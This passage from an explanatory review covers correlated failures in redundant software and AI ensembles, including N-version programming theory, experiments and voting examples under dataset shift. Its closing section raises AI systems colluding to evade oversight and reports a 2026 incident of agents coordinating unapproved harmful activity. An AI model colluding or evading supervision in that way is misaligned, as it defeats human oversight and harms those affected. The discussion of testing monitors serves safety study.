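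Questions about invented concepts are unfamiliar to every model. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models from four families write multiple-choice questions about concepts that don't exist and mark one option as correct. When models answered one another's questions, they picked the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the model writing the question had first written a paragraph about the concept, the figure was 86%, even though the answering model never saw the paragraph.

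The researchers tried to guess the answers themselves and did much worse. Some cues were simple, such as the marked option often being the longest, but none of those tested explained the models' success. Large models from before ChatGPT could not guess the answers successfully. The percentages exclude questions that a model declined to answer, and some models often declined when there was no paragraph. Declining was the better response here. A user who saw only the answers could mistake the agreement for knowledge.

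Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also removed the meaning from the questions. They showed models 10,000 strings of random characters, each followed by an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. Agreement between some pairs of models reached 0.35 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Kappa accounts for how often each model picks each letter, so a shared preference for one letter can't explain the result. The models must have responded in similar ways to particular strings. Neither experiment has right answers, so they can't measure error correlation, but they count against the idea that models answer at random when they lack the relevant knowledge.

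The evidence is clearer that shared errors become harder to detect under a shift. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims among those that two models both accepted. On the kinds of claims it was trained on, the detector ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time. On new datasets, this fell to between 64% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The rewritten questions in *CoLoTa* and the matched questions in *CommonWhy* nearly provide the missing comparison, since they change how well known the subject is while keeping the reasoning much the same. The published accuracies don't show how many of the extra errors on lesser-known subjects the models share, but researchers could check by comparing the models' answers question by question.

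## What the evidence implies for redundant AI systems

An operator who relies on two AI systems needs to know how often they will err together, whatever the cause. Software engineers worked on the same question in the 1980s, when some safety-critical projects had separate teams write the same program, then ran the versions side by side and compared their outputs or took the majority's answer. This practice is known as N-version programming. If each program failed on one input in a thousand and the failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. That estimate is too optimistic, and the theory that explains why also applies to ensembles.

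### Why separately built members fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) treats writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs that people might write for the task. The probability that a program drawn this way fails on input *x* is *q*(*x*). The model arguably suits deep ensembles better than it suits programs, because training with a new seed really does draw a network at random from those the training recipe can produce.

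Take two members, drawn independently, and give both the same input. Each fails with probability *q*(*x*), so both fail with probability *q*(*x*)². Over all inputs, the joint failure rate is the average of *q*². Since a variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average,

joint failure rate = (average of *q*)² + variance of *q*

If errors were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. Even members whose builders never communicated will therefore fail together more often than chance, because some inputs are harder than others.

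Variation in how difficult inputs are can greatly increase the number of programs needed for a reliable majority vote, even when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, a program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of all programs to fail. Five programs would bring the majority's failure rate below one in a billion if their errors were independent, but with the varying difficulty it takes seventeen.

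For language models, a baseline that adjusts for question difficulty counts the joint failures due to this variance as expected. The formula gives an average over possible pairs, so a particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs.

### Combining different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to members that come from different methods, such as different programming languages or, for AI systems, different training data. Each method has its own difficulty function, and

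joint failure rate = average of *q*ᴬ × average of *q*ᴮ + covariance of *q*ᴬ and *q*ᴮ

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so members from different methods can fail together less often than they would if their errors were independent. Suppose that on half of all inputs, 35% of method A's members and 5% of method B's are wrong, and that on the other half these rates are swapped. Every member is then wrong on 20% of inputs overall. Two members from the same method are both wrong on 6.25% of inputs, but two members from different methods are both wrong on only 1.75%, compared with 4% if errors were independent.

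Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They report that Littlewood and Miller estimated the correlation from two experiments and found it positive in one and negative in the other, but the experiment with the negative correlation was rather contrived, with deliberately planted errors.

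Mixing methods can help even if the covariance is positive. A mixed pair never fails together more often than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair, because (*q*ᴬ − *q*ᴮ)² can't be negative. But it can do worse than the better of those pairs. Suppose A's members err on 20% of one half of the inputs and none of the other, while B's members err on 30% of the first half and 90% of the second. Two of A's members fail together on 2% of all inputs, but a mixed pair fails together on 3%, even though the two methods have very different weaknesses.

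### Programs from students and from coding agents

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Programs that passed 200 random tests then ran on a million more, and Knight and Leveson compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

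Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of tests. Still, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed.

A preliminary analysis found that every fault the programs had in common occurred at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification.

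Voting was still worthwhile. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the average three-program vote failed about a tenth as often as the average single program, although some votes were less reliable than some single programs.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Forty-eight programs, produced with various combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, passed the 200 tests. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with an expected 115. Many of these failures traced back to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting cut the mean number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios had no failures. The proportional gain was smaller than for the students' programs, but still considerable.

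Neither experiment involved a dataset shift. The programs failed together on the ordinary range of inputs, before anything had changed.

### A three-member vote before and after a shift

An invented example with three members answering yes-or-no questions shows what a shift can add. In-distribution, each member's error probability *q* is 0.01 on 95% of inputs and 0.8 on the other 5%, so one member errs on 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 4.95% of inputs. The chance that at least two of the three err on an input is 3*q*² − 2*q*³, which is 0.0003 for the easy inputs and 0.896 for the hard ones. The majority is therefore wrong on 4.5% of all inputs. After the shift, 60% of inputs have *q* = 0.1 and 40% have *q* = 0.85.

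| | Before the shift | Before, if errors were independent | After the shift | After, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member wrong | 4.95% | 4.95% | 40% | 40% |
| Majority wrong | 4.5% | 0.7% | 39% | 35% |
| All three wrong | 2.6% | 0.01% | 25% | 6.4% |
| Members disagree | 5.2% | 14% | 31.5% | 72% |
| Unanimous answers that are wrong | 2.7% | 0.01% | 36% | 23% |

Voting barely helps before the shift because nearly all the errors fall on inputs that most members get wrong. It barely helps after the shift either, because each member is wrong almost half the time. Even if their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on 35% of inputs.

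Disagreement has grown sixfold, and the error correlation between two members has fallen from 0.63 to 0.56. The ensemble is more diverse by both measures, as in the two-classifier example, but all three members are wrong together almost ten times as often.

Adding members wouldn't improve the vote. In a very large ensemble, the majority is wrong on nearly every input with *q* above one half, so its error rate approaches the share of such inputs, which is 5% before the shift and 40% after. Three members is the best size both before and after the shift, and before the shift a very large ensemble would do slightly worse than a single member. Eckhardt and Lee describe the same effect. They also prove that if no input has *q* above one half, a vote is on average at least as reliable as a single member.

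### Voting, backup and alarm

How much redundancy helps depends on how the operator uses the answers. Voting works only if a majority of members are right, while a backup requires just one sound member. The operator can also treat disagreement as a warning without knowing which member is right, but will get no warning when all the members give the same wrong answer.

The same ensemble members can be ideal for one use and harmful for another. Suppose three groups of inputs each make up 10% of the total. Member A fails on the first and second groups, B on the second and third, and C on the first and third. Each member is wrong on 20% of inputs, but the majority is wrong on 30%, because two of the three fail on every input in these groups. Three copies of A would be wrong on only 20%. A, B and C are still ideal as backups, because at least one of them is right on every input, and as an alarm,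 because they disagree whenever any of them is wrong.

A redundant system also needs a way to act on the correct answer when its members disagree. In the reactor protection systems that Littlewood and colleagues describe, either of two programs can shut down the plant, so protection fails only if both miss the danger. However, either program can also shut the plant down needlessly. An operator who gets conflicting diagnoses from two AI systems has no equivalent rule unless one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

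Knight and Leveson give two examples of systems that treat disagreement as an alarm. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount, leaving the crew to use backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs disagreed. These responses were safe, but neither system could respond when both programs made the same error. In the invented vote, agreement becomes much less reliable after the shift, when 36% of unanimous answers are wrong, up from 2.7%.

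For language models, too, the effect of diversity depends on the decision rule. Under majority voting, the more diverse groups that Tieman and Markou selected gave fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar accuracy. When at least four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups abstained more often but were no more accurate on the questions they answered.

### What one dataset allows

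Operators often have only one dataset. For tasks with two labels, *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) proves limits on how far a better training method can reduce joint failures in this situation. The paper examines how likely all *k* members are to be wrong on a given input, and traces such failures to the training data and the seeds.

Training ensemble members with new random seeds doesn't help if the problem is in their training data. Suppose a group of qualified loan applicants makes up 0.1% of the population. A dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them, in which case every member may reject the whole group. Each member could approve different kinds of unfamiliar applicant, but covering enough kinds would require approving so many unqualified people that the members would no longer be accurate. A larger dataset reduces the chance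 of missing the group, to below 1% with about 4,600 people and below 0.01% with about 9,200.

Cohen and colleagues prove that for some tasks, whatever the training method, the dataset must grow in proportion to log(1/*γ*) to reduce the chance of a shared failure on an input to *γ*. The theorem doesn't cover dataset shift, but if a shift made a group missing from the dataset common, the shared failure would become common too.

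If failures depend mainly on the seed, retraining on the same data can help. The researchers show this for replicable algorithms, which usually give the same answer on an input when the training data change but the seed doesn't. Let *ρ* be the chance that two training sets lead to different answers with the same seed, and *q* the chance, below one half, that one run errs on the input. Then, with probability at least 1 − √*ρ* over the choice of training data,

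chance that all *k* runs err ≤ (2*q* + √*ρ*)^*k*

With *q* = 0.05 and *ρ* = 0.01, this chance would be at most 0.8% for three runs and about 0.03% for five, for at least 90% of training sets. The guarantee holds because a replicable algorithm's answer depends mostly on the seed. If the algorithm is usually right on the input, most seeds must give the right answer, so several new seeds are unlikely to all give a wrong one.

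Replicable training needs a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues usually prefer to give each member its own part of a larger dataset. Their analysis of splitting a fixed dataset in two is also favourable, but it assumes correct labels and a model class that contains a perfect classifier. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found in experiments that resampling the data for each network hurt their ensembles, though they measured the ensemble's performance, not how often all its members failed at once.

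Shared pretraining adds another source of joint failure. Suppose that, for some input, members fine-tuned from one pretraining run in ten each have a 90% chance of error, and members from the other nine never err. The probability that three members all err is 0.09³, or about 0.07%, if they come from separate pretraining runs, and 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 7.3%, if they come from the same run. This is the same calculation as Eckhardt and Lee's, with pretraining runs in place of inputs.

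### Whether every system will fail at once

The evidence on seeds makes it look less likely that all members will fail on the same input, while the evidence on shared data and shortcuts makes it look more likely. Either outcome is compatible with the same error rate. Suppose a shift raises every member's error rate to 40%. If each member independently has a 0.4 probability of failing on every input, ten members all fail on about 0.01% of inputs. If every possible member fails on the same 40% of inputs and no others, all ten fail on 40%.

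Underspecified training moves *q* away from 0 and 1. This helps explain why ImageNet networks that differed only in seed disagreed so much more on ObjectNet, and why some copies of BERT handled swapped subjects and objects far better than others. Shortcuts and missing data push *q* towards 1 on the inputs they affect. Nearly all of those BERT copies failed on passive sentences, and every network that learned the digit shortcut would fail on the same trucks. An operator can therefore expect some variation between separately trained systems, but can't count on it for the inputs that matter most.

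The variation is also more useful for backup than for voting. On inputs with *q* = 0.85, a large vote is almost always wrong, but at least one of ten members is right about 80% of the time, though the operator still has to work out which one.

Deployed copies of one trained model have none of this variation. Thousands of copies with the same weights amount to a single draw from the training process, so an input that reliably makes one copy fail will make the others fail too.

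### Testing a proposed set of systems

An operator can't infer how often systems will fail together from the number of vendors or from disagreement alone. A useful test runs all the proposed systems on the same labelled inputs, including inputs from the shifts the operator expects, and counts how often two or more are wrong at once. If the systems vote, the test should count how often the majority is wrong. If disagreement triggers an alarm, it should count how often all the systems give the same wrong answer.

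Showing that joint failures are rare takes many tests. Being 99% confident that a system fails on at most one input in a thousand requires about 4,600 tests without a failure. This follows from the standard calculation that Littlewood and colleagues give for single programs, and the same number applies to joint failures. The calculation holds only if the tests resemble the inputs in use, so a good result on familiar images or on one kind of shift may not carry over to other kinds of shift.

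The count also needs a stated baseline. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, use each program's own number of failures:

expected joint failures = failures of the first × failures of the second / number of tests

Because this formula treats all tests as equally hard, the researchers analyse ordinary tests and edge cases separately. They also calculate how much voting helps, as a share of the improvement expected if errors were independent. They applied the method to programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the expected improvement. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected improvement. The choice of models mattered much more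 than the programming language or the prompt.

This ratio can mislead by itself. In the hypothetical three-member example, the vote achieves about 10% of the expected improvement before the shift and 16% after it, even though the majority is wrong nearly nine times as often after the shift. An operator should therefore also check the raw failure rates and compare the vote with the best single system, which sometimes does better.

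Nogueira and colleagues also inspected the programs by hand and found that different patterns of failure often came from the same fault. Two systems can therefore look fairly independent on one set of tests and still share a weakness that other inputs would expose.

### Errors, goals and coordination

Classification errors don't measure whether AI systems share goals or would act together. Two systems that misread different medical scans might still both help a third avoid oversight. Eckhardt and Lee's formula also assumes that members answer separately, whereas AI agents can communicate. Tieman and Markou cite the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of agents coordinated harmful activity that no operator had approved, and refusals were rare. They leave open whether their measure of diversity, which predicts shared wrong answers, also applies to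 groups of interacting agents. An operator who wants one system to supervise another would have to test directly whether the supervisor reports misbehaviour, for instance by planting some.
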